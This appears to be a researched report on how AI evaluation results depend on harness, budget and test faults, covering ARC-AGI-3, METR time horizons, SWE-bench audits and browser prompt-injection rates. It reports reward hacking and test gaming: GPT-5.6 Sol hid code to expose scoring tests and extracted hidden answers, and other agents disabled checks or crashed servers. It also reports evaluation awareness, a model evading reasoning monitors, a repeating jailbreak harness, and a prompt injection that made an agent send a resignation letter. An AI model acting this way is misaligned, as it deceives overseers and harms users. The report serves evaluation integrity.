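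Launch reports also end when evidence from real use starts to arrive. In August 2026, the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a simulated self-harm test, but OpenAI saw no decline in online experiments with users. OpenAI promised to investigate the difference after launch. A page of running results is the natural place to publish its findings.

OpenAI described the hub as a snapshot of a subset of its tests, to be read alongside the system cards. That is reasonable, but it lets the company choose which results to keep showing. A selective page can be useful if its owner keeps the old figures and says when it drops a test. The hub's surviving text has one "last updated" date and no list of past changes, so readers who see a better score cannot tell whether the model improved or OpenAI changed the test.

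OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* avoids much of this difficulty by comparing two dated versions of ChatGPT's default model, one from 15 August 2025 and one launched on 3 October. Readers can still see the older result and what the update changed. OpenAI could have done the same for ChatGPT Work in October 2026 by repeating the confirmation and prompt-injection tests when Terra became some customers' default. It would need to do this while it can still run the old configuration, because a missing baseline is hard to recreate once the model or browser is gone.

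## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing the model. Its post, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same test. The scores differ because the harnesses differed in what they let the model remember from one move to the next.

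### What the test measures

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The agent chooses an action, sees what changes, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, so recalling facts won't help.

To set a human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. An agent's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that baseline, so an agent that wanders a lot before finishing a level scores less than one that goes straight to the goal. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

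Anyone can play the public games. ARC Prize keeps a "Semi-Private" set for testing leading models through their developers' servers, under agreements that the developers will not retain the data. Both of Astra's scores come from this set.

### What differed between the harnesses

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes to itself and choose which to carry forward. Astra developed a compact shorthand for these notes. One note recorded the turn, Astra's position on the grid, that it was carrying nothing, and that it faced west.

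The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, these preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and apply compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue from a shorter version. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort (costs here are rounded to the nearest \$100):

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
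|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | \$49,800 | \$23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | \$38,200 | \$21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | \$48,100 | \$19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | \$40,700 | \$18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | \$37,300 | \$18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | \$26,100 | \$17,300 |

The reasoning setting hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter but affects it a great deal in the Standard harness, so a report that named the model and the reasoning setting but not the harness would omit the most important fact. Oddly, Astra scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so there is no way to tell whether this is chance. All twelve runs also cost more than the \$10,000 cap in ARC Prize's testing policy, and neither the policy nor the post explains why.

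Memory matters this much because the games reward learning over many moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness of the time discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

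OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old moves instead of dropping them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. ARC Prize's earlier study, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, examined logs to find out why models failed. OpenAI's experiment suggests that some failures that look like poor reasoning in such logs are caused by lost memory.

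### What each score supports

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models through the same interface. Astra scored 62.7% on this measure, about eight times Sol's 7.8%. ARC Prize uses the Provider Adapter score to measure how well a model performs with its developer's own memory features. For Astra, any customer building on OpenAI's API can switch these features on.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that either score shows artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work.

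The Standard comparison is not fully neutral, because the same interface can suit one company's model better than another's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* raises the possibility that ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings open to every API customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

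ARC Prize seems right to be wary of custom harnesses. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers \$2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes tests that researchers ran with Duke University. With a harness made by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill being measured came from the people who wrote the harness.

### How OpenAI and the press reported the scores

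The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Its results table lists that score alongside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote says Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed, but doesn't mention that the other two scores came from a different harness. The table also omits the 62.7%.

A reader of that table would attribute the whole jump from 7.8% to 99.9% to the new model. The public games results suggest that the Provider Adapter would have raised Sol's score too, though by an unknown amount on the Semi-Private set. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by printing 62.7%, or by asking ARC Prize to run Sol again with the adapter.

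The table also uses the highest score at any reasoning effort. Choosing the best of six runs makes little difference here, since the lowest adapter score is 96.7%, but on a noisier test it could considerably overstate a model's performance.

The comparison spread to outlets such as the technology site TNW, which admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage set 99.9% against 7.8% without mentioning the harness. Other writers did better. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, led with the Standard result and named the adapter behind the higher score. The software developer Simon Willison led with 99.9% but named both harnesses and gave the cost of each run. Later, Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* listed 99.9% among Astra's striking results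 without naming the harness there, although it goes on to explain how much harnesses matter.

ARC Prize's own summary can lead readers to make the same mistake. The foundation promised to label every result with the harness used, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that results may use either harness. But in late November 2026, its *Results* page had one ARC-AGI-3 column and none for the harness. It listed GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, the same mismatch as on OpenAI's launch page. By then models from Google and Anthropic had passed 97%, so the test could no longer separate the leaders very well, whichever harness they used.

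### How the rest of the setup changes a score

Memory also affects results on more practical tasks. OpenAI reports that when the harness used compaction, GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. An agent may find a password early in an attack and need it much later. If the harness has dropped that part of the conversation, the agent has to find the password again or give up.

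Compaction can lose details, so OpenAI gave Codex an optional way to keep notes and search older parts of a conversation. OpenAI announced on the Astra launch page that this would become the default for Astra within weeks. After that change, a customer using Codex would have a different memory system from the one ARC Prize tested, even though the model name would be the same.

Tools let the model solve a task differently. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness that lets the model run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find a path, added one for combat and one to predict patrols, and then checked its predictions against the game. ARC Prize attributes PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together and warns that the human players had no such tools.

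Testers can easily miss the effect of a larger budget unless they try several budgets. On a cyber range run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's playbook. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have had no sign that the result was low.

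Retries also raise scores. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol's score rose from 55.9% to 68.7%. The higher figures are meaningful to a user only if the user can tell a right answer from a wrong one and can afford the extra attempts.

Safeguards usually lower a capability score and improve a safety score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran it without the safeguards of the released product. At launch, that product refused to write even a proof-of-concept attack. OpenAI also measured misbehaviour on computer-use tasks with and without Auto-review, a check that can block an agent's actions. The check reduced Sol's rate from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4%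 to 1.8%. This narrowed the gap between them from 19.6 points to 2.5, and the smaller gap is closer to what a customer who leaves the check on would notice.

Attackers also build harnesses. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that repeated the jailbreak at every turn, which kept the model jailbroken through long tasks. A test using only single prompts could have missed how serious the weakness was.

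### What OpenAI's playbook asks testers to report

OpenAI published its playbook for third-party evaluations on 29 May 2026, three months before Astra's launch. It asks testers to choose a harness according to the claim they want to support:

| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have | Harness, tools, guidance on elicitation, budget, tokens, cost and time, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claim |
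| One agent does better than another | Fixed tasks, scoring and budget, in a shared harness or a set of standard ones chosen beforehand | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, efficiency and known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand an attack | A setup that produces the strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question | The behaviour tested, safeguard configuration, attack strategy, harness and effort allowed |

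The playbook closes with a list of details that OpenAI wants future reporting standards to require, subject to security and confidentiality:

- the claim the test is meant to support
- enough about the tasks to show which skills or failures they test
- the tested system, including the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost, with the expected cost per success where that applies
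- the methods used to draw out the result, and how closely the test matches the broader claim
- the checks for reward hacking, evaluation awareness and other problems that could invalidate the score, and how confirmed cases affected it.

This list is good for interpreting a result on the day it comes out, but it doesn't include the test date or any indication of when to repeat the test.

The playbook's most useful rule is that testers should report a score as a lower bound if performance is still improving at the largest budget they can manage. Astra's results show why. In the Standard harness, its score was still rising at the highest reasoning setting, though the gains had shrunk from 16.2 points between medium and high to 4.5 and then 3.4. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but a tester who saw only the Standard results might have concluded that its limit was not far above 62.7%.

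METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised the same concern before the playbook did, in its 2024 guidelines on eliciting capabilities. It asked testers to separate real failures from spurious ones, such as a refusal or a badly formatted command, that a little more work on the setup could fix. Today's harnesses do more, but testers still have to judge whether each failure is real or spurious.

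OpenAI has an interest in these methods because evaluators use them to judge its models. It suggests its own Codex command-line tool as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. The tool is open source, but OpenAI develops it alongside its own models, and a competitor's model may do worse in it. In the July post, OpenAI likewise recommended relying on tests that use its own products' settings. But the playbook also recommends the strongest credible setup when testers look for dangerous capabilities. Such tests could oblige OpenAI to add safeguards or delay a release, so this advice is easier to trust because it goes against the company's short-term interest.

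The playbook calls for a label on any comparison between systems in different optimised setups, but the ARC-AGI-3 row on OpenAI's launch page for Astra had only its footnote. The same page handles the computer-use safety test much better. For that test, OpenAI ran the models in one generic harness, without the extra protections of its own products, and explained this in the main text.

### Two opposite mistakes

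An evaluation can miss a dangerous capability if the setup is weak, or make a product look better than the version people buy if the setup is strong. An invented example shows how the same pair of tests can lead to both mistakes.

Suppose a company tests one model on 100 software bugs and 100 simulated networks that the model must try to break into. The basic setup allows one attempt and \$2 of computing per task, with the product's safeguards on. The strong setup allows five attempts and \$40 of computing per task, with better memory, more tools, and the safeguards off.

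| Setup | Cost per task | Bugs fixed | Networks broken into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, as sold | \$2 | 52 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Strong | \$40 | 78 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

If the company tells a regulator only that its model breaks into 4% of networks, the regulator may underestimate the risk, because someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards could build the strong setup and break into 45%. Even a 4% success rate is a concern. At \$2 an attempt, an attacker who doesn't care which network they break into would pay about \$50 per success (\$2 ÷ 0.04). This is why OpenAI asks for the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate.

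If the product page says the agent fixes 78% of bugs, a customer with 1,000 similar bugs would expect about 220 failures and get about 480. The strong setup is also poor value for this work, costing roughly \$51 per fixed bug (\$40 ÷ 0.78) compared with just under \$4 (\$2 ÷ 0.52).

The company should give the regulator the 45%, described as a lower bound if the score was still rising, and give the customer the 52%. Publishing all four numbers with their setups would serve both and make it harder to quote only the flattering number in each case.

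### A safety test run twice

Safety results also depend on the setup, but two teams rarely run the same safety test on the same models in environments they built separately. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea did so in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports their tests of whether agents leak sensitive information during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved.

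Each institute wrote six scenarios, and both ran all twelve. In one, an agent schedules a meeting with another company and emails a summary of the previous meeting. The meeting notes include a reminder to consider suing that company, which the agent must share only with colleagues. Both institutes used agents built on the same three unnamed models and ran each model ten times on every scenario.

Singapore wrote its own testing software and mostly used simulated tools. Korea built on Inspect, an existing testing framework, and connected some agents to live services. Both used another language model to play the user. In Singapore's tests, the simulated user and the agent took turns in conversation, while in Korea's the agent had to call the simulated user as a tool when it had a question.

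A run counted as fully safe if the agent met every safety criterion that applied, and fully correct if it met every criterion for doing the job. The table gives the share of runs in each category, with Singapore's result first and Korea's second:

| Scenarios written by | Model | Fully safe | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 52% / 57% | 38% / 42% |
| Singapore | B | 100% / 98% | 58% / 35% |
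| Singapore | C | 55% / 47% | 50% / 43% |
| Korea | A | 46% / 40% | 71% / 70% |
| Korea | B | 60% / 53% | 75% / 67% |
| Korea | C | 37% / 38% | 65% / 50% |

The safety results agree fairly well. The two institutes' rates differ by at most eight points, and both found Model B the safest on both sets of scenarios. Both also found that a model can do the job well without handling data safely. In one scenario, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop order demands the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C did the job correctly every time but always broke at least one safety rule. In Korea's runs, the same two models were fully safe no more than a fifth of the time.

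The correctness results agree less. On Singapore's scenarios, Model B had the highest share of fully correct runs of any model in Singapore's environment and the lowest in Korea's. Its drop from 58% to 35% is about 2.6 standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain it, though this is the largest of six gaps. If each criterion counts separately, Model B leads on those scenarios in both environments. A company choosing an agent by its share of fully correct runs could pick a different model depending on which institute's results it used.

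Some of the agreement on safety is weaker than it looks. Baek and colleagues left out safety criteria when the agent hadn't reached the risky step, since an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it. For Model C on Korea's scenarios, this removed 19% of the criteria in Korea's environment but under 3% in Singapore's. Singapore also excluded 17 runs that hit its step limit, while Korea had none to exclude. So Model C's rates of 37% and 38% come from rather different sets of runs.

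The two environments weren't fully independent either. The institutes shared the scenarios and criteria, and both used the same fourth model to play the user and judge the results. People checked about a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's, so judging errors probably don't explain much of the difference in scores. But any gap in the scenarios would have affected both institutes equally, and a team that wrote its own leakage tests might rank the models differently. Buyers also can't apply the results to a product, because Baek and colleagues disclose only that A and B are large closed models and C is a large open-weight one.

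## METR and SWE-bench: published scores that changed after the tests were checked

A tester can describe its setup in full and still publish a wrong score, because the agent may have cheated on some tasks or the test may have rejected correct answers. During 2026 METR, the nonprofit evaluator, revised its estimates for many models, and OpenAI withdrew its support for two programming benchmarks. Both did so because people had rechecked the tests, the calculations or the records of individual runs, not because the models had changed.

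### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, expresses an agent's ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time people typically take on tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

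The calculation starts with about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, for most tasks, METR timed skilled professionals doing the work and took the geometric mean of the successful times. It estimates the time for tasks without reliable measurements. The agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

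METR fits a curve to these results. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives the agent's chance of success on a task as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, and $h$ and $\beta$ are the two numbers METR estimates for each agent. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a task's length from 10 minutes to 20 changes the exponent by the same amount as doubling it from 5 hours to 10. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

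Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon:

$$h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is always shorter than $h$ because the agent fails more often on longer tasks. The gap can be very large. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those values imply a slope of about 0.58, shallow enough that the agent would still pass about 30% of 20-hour tasks. With the same 50% horizon and a slope twice as steep, its 80% horizon would have been about 88 minutes.

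A customer choosing tasks to hand over would probably find the 27 minutes more useful, but METR doesn't estimate it separately. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks independently. METR demonstrated the effect by changing every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. Although this could only improve the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

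The estimates are also imprecise. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gives a 95% interval for Opus 4.5 of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author, who helped develop the measure, admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen. Someone buying a browser agent should not rely on a horizon that METR measured on software tasks.

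### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use for scoring. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

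The report, METR (2026), gives three estimates of Sol's 50% horizon, depending on what happens to the cheating runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for customers, who can't use a program that passes its tests by copying the answers. But it may underestimate capability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut.

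Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been most informative about Sol, so the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for the wrong skill. All the estimates except the lowest are also far above 16 hours, and METR had already called its task suite unreliable beyond that point.

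METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. If a system card quoted only "11.3 hours", readers might think that METR had based this conclusion on the time horizon.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers identified reward hacking and METR stopped counting those runs as successes. Changing how cheating was counted changed GPT-5.4's estimate by a factor of about two and Sol's by a factor of more than twenty. A reader can't estimate one model's correction from another's, so the tester has to publish the result with and without it.

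Some of Sol's cheating may also be due to METR's setup, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report because OpenAI had given METR confidential information. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

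### What testers find in the records of runs

A run record, or transcript, contains the instructions, the model's messages, its requests to tools and what the tools returned. It shows how an agent got its score. Reading every record by hand is rarely practical, so METR uses language models, keyword searches and some manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs.

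The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a similar tool and searched its own past evaluations. Hamin and Edelman, who described the results for CAISI in November 2025, divide cheating into two types. In solution contamination, the agent gets the answer, for example by finding a walkthrough online. In grader gaming, the agent exploits the scoring, for example by disabling a program's checks so that the program passes.

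They report how many runs ended in success because of cheating, as a share of all runs:

- On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, at least 0.3%.
- On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% from newer versions of the code and 0.2% from disabled checks.
- On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, at least 4.8%. The task was to exploit a particular software flaw, but agents simply crashed the server by overloading it.

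If testers had reported the average success rate over these runs, cheating would have added at least 4.8 points on CVE-Bench and almost nothing on the other two. These are lower bounds because the search can miss cases, and they average over models that may differ a lot. The rates also come from agents that CAISI had tested by late 2025, and Sol's results suggest they would be a poor guide to newer agents.

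In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI reports that its own instructions were partly at fault. It had never told agents that crashing the server didn't count on CVE-Bench. It had also forbidden them to look up any additional information about the flaw, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. After CAISI rewrote the rules, a crash counted as a failure.

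CAISI had run SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned only from other testers' published transcripts that they ran it offline. It now runs coding tests offline too. Earlier, when people found that agents could look up fixes in a project's version history, outsiders could use SWE-bench's public records to check how much this had affected the leaderboard.

Records can also show that a score is too low. UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting 71 hacking challenges ten times each. One model, which it called B4, failed to engage with the task in about 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were some version of an apology and a refusal. B4 submitted most of these messages as answers, using the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

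Suppose a model refuses 30% of attempts and succeeds in 40% of the rest. Its reported success rate would be 28% ($0.7 \times 0.4$), which might describe the product fairly but would understate the model's capability. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had never tried. UK AISI also found that two models barely used their reasoning mode even though testers had set it to "high", so even an accurate list of settings would have misled readers about how those models had worked.

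Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it had reason to believe that a high score might lead its developer to erase some of its abilities or block its release. It didn't, scoring 100% on two question sets and 99.6% on a third task, according to OpenAI. But in 52% of samples in this condition, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the counterfactual versions.

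The headline score needs no deduction here, because the answers were right, but the awareness affects what conclusions the score can support. If GPT-5.5 behaved well because it recognised the test, the result would reveal little about how it behaves in a situation it takes to be real. The 52% means that Apollo's result can't rule this out, but it doesn't show that it happened. In other tests, awareness can make a model look safer or less capable than it is.

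Reviewers also depend on the reasoning that models reveal. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that the new model was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that future versions will always detect when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. A comparison of two models is far too little evidence for that conclusion, but he is right that reading the reasoning may become less informative.

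METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. But METR also worried that if a later model showed much less cheating, it could be unclear whether the model had stopped cheating or become better at hiding it. A published cheating rate should therefore always be labelled "detected" and include a description of how the testers looked for cheating.

### METR's revisions of its own measure

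METR released a new version of its task suite in January 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) reports adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. METR also moved the tests to different software, but it attributes only a small share of the changes in scores to that move.

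The models' time horizons changed even though the models were the same:

| Model | Original suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

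Progress also looked faster, because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites don't measure exactly the same thing, but it considers the new one better overall. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the strongest models. However, METR had human times for only five of those 31.

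On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its calculation, a penalty on steep slopes that had made every fitted curve a little too flat. Because a strong agent passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve can match its results only by crossing 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. It generally raised the 80% horizons, so the 27 minutes METR had calculated for Opus 4.5 before the correction was probably too low even on the original tasks.

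After finding one mistake, METR checked how much its other choices mattered. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of tasks happened to suit the model. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range that includes both estimates.

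Outsiders can check these estimates because METR publishes its data and code. In a blog post on 29 November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised individual horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler acknowledges that the check can't show whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the trend as well.

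So the trend across many models is more reliable than the value for any one of them. METR has long described the trend as its main result, but system cards and product pages quote the less reliable value for a single model.

METR changed the suite again in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from new evaluations, which include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A long horizon on tasks that a program can score evidently does not carry over to all research work.

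The same article attributes a doubling time of four months to METR's original plot, but the original estimate was about seven months. The shorter figure came from later models and a revised suite. Mistakes like this are easy to make when every edition of a measure has the same name, so a quoted time horizon needs the suite version and calculation date next to it. METR's own page is a good example because it keeps the original estimates beside the current ones and has a dated list of changes, including the March correction.

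### How SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro lost OpenAI's support

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a description of each bug and checks its fix with tests the agent cannot see. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after programmers screened an earlier one for unfair tasks, and companies came to use it widely to compare coding agents.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that could reject a correct solution. For example, a test may require a function name that isn't in the bug description. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

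The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI checked, which were ones that models often failed and so were more likely to be faulty. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent that fixed every bug correctly could therefore score as low as 84% if it didn't guess what the faulty tests required. Agents that scored higher may have been better at programming, or may have remembered the original fixes.

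In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, a newer test of the same kind. It had judged about 30% of the 731 tasks, or about 220, to be broken.

Correcting an old SWE-bench Pro score requires the agent's result on each task and a list of the tasks that OpenAI rejected. The percentage alone is not enough. Suppose an agent passed 439 of the 731 tasks, or 60%. Its score on the 511 sound tasks could be anywhere from 43% (219 tasks), if it passed all 220 broken ones, to 86% (439 tasks), if it failed all the broken ones.

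The audits also call for some caution, because OpenAI sells coding agents that compete on these benchmarks and deciding that a test is unfair involves judgement. A company might look harder for faults in tasks its own models fail. Publishing the verdict on each task lets others dispute it, and several developers could agree on one corrected set of tasks instead of each choosing its own.

### What to do with system cards that quote a withdrawn test

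System cards and product pages issued before the audits still contain scores from these benchmarks. There is a good argument for keeping the old scores, since a system card records what the developer knew at launch, and deleting them could hide how the company made its decision. The developer can still add a note about the audit beside each score, because someone who opens the card a year later would otherwise have no reason to suspect that the test had been re-examined.

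A dated warning should therefore come first in every case. It can be short: "In July 2026 OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in this test to be broken. We have not recalculated this score." A developer that disagrees with the audit can add its reasons. The warning must appear in the original document as well as any later one. A reader of o3's original card, for example, would not have seen the lower laboratory-protocol score in the later card for ChatGPT Agent.

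A developer can go further and correct the score without rerunning the agent if the fault lies in the scoring or the calculation and the developer has kept the result of every task. It can drop the broken tasks or rescore the saved solutions with repaired tests. METR made this kind of correction in March. The developer should publish the new figure next to the old one, with the reason for the change. Rescoring cannot repair results when the model saw the answers in training, because the saved solutions will look just as good as ones the model worked out itself.

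Re-measuring costs the most and is not always possible. When METR introduced its new suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. It also left out models that were far from the frontier when they came out. That was reasonable for METR, which wanted to follow the trend, but a company whose customers still use an older agent can't leave it out for the same reason.

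If customers are using an old score to choose a product that is still on sale, the developer should run the agent again on a sound test. For a retired product, a warning is enough. Retesting is most urgent when a developer used a low coding score as evidence that its model was not dangerous. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look weaker than it is, so the developer should retest before relying on that conclusion, even if the new score would be no use in advertising.

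## Prompt-injection rates for browser agents

METR and OpenAI corrected scores that came from faulty tests. A prompt-injection rate can go out of date even if the test was sound and the agent hasn't changed, because attackers keep finding methods that the testers didn't try.

A browser agent passes its user's request and the contents of the pages it visits to the same model. The model can't reliably tell which instructions come from the user, so it may follow one that a stranger has left in a web page or an email. This is serious because the agent often works inside the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. Knowing how often such attacks succeed helps people decide whether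 to let an agent into their email. Many can't find out, since most of the AI Agent Index's safety fields for browser agents are empty.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published its first prompt-injection rates in August 2025, when it began a trial of its Chrome extension with 1,000 customers. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* covers 123 test cases from 29 attack scenarios. In November 2025 Anthropic reported results from an automated attacker that tries and combines known techniques. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a larger test of several models in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product that can use a browser.

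| Date | Agent tested | Attempts | Attacks adapted? | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
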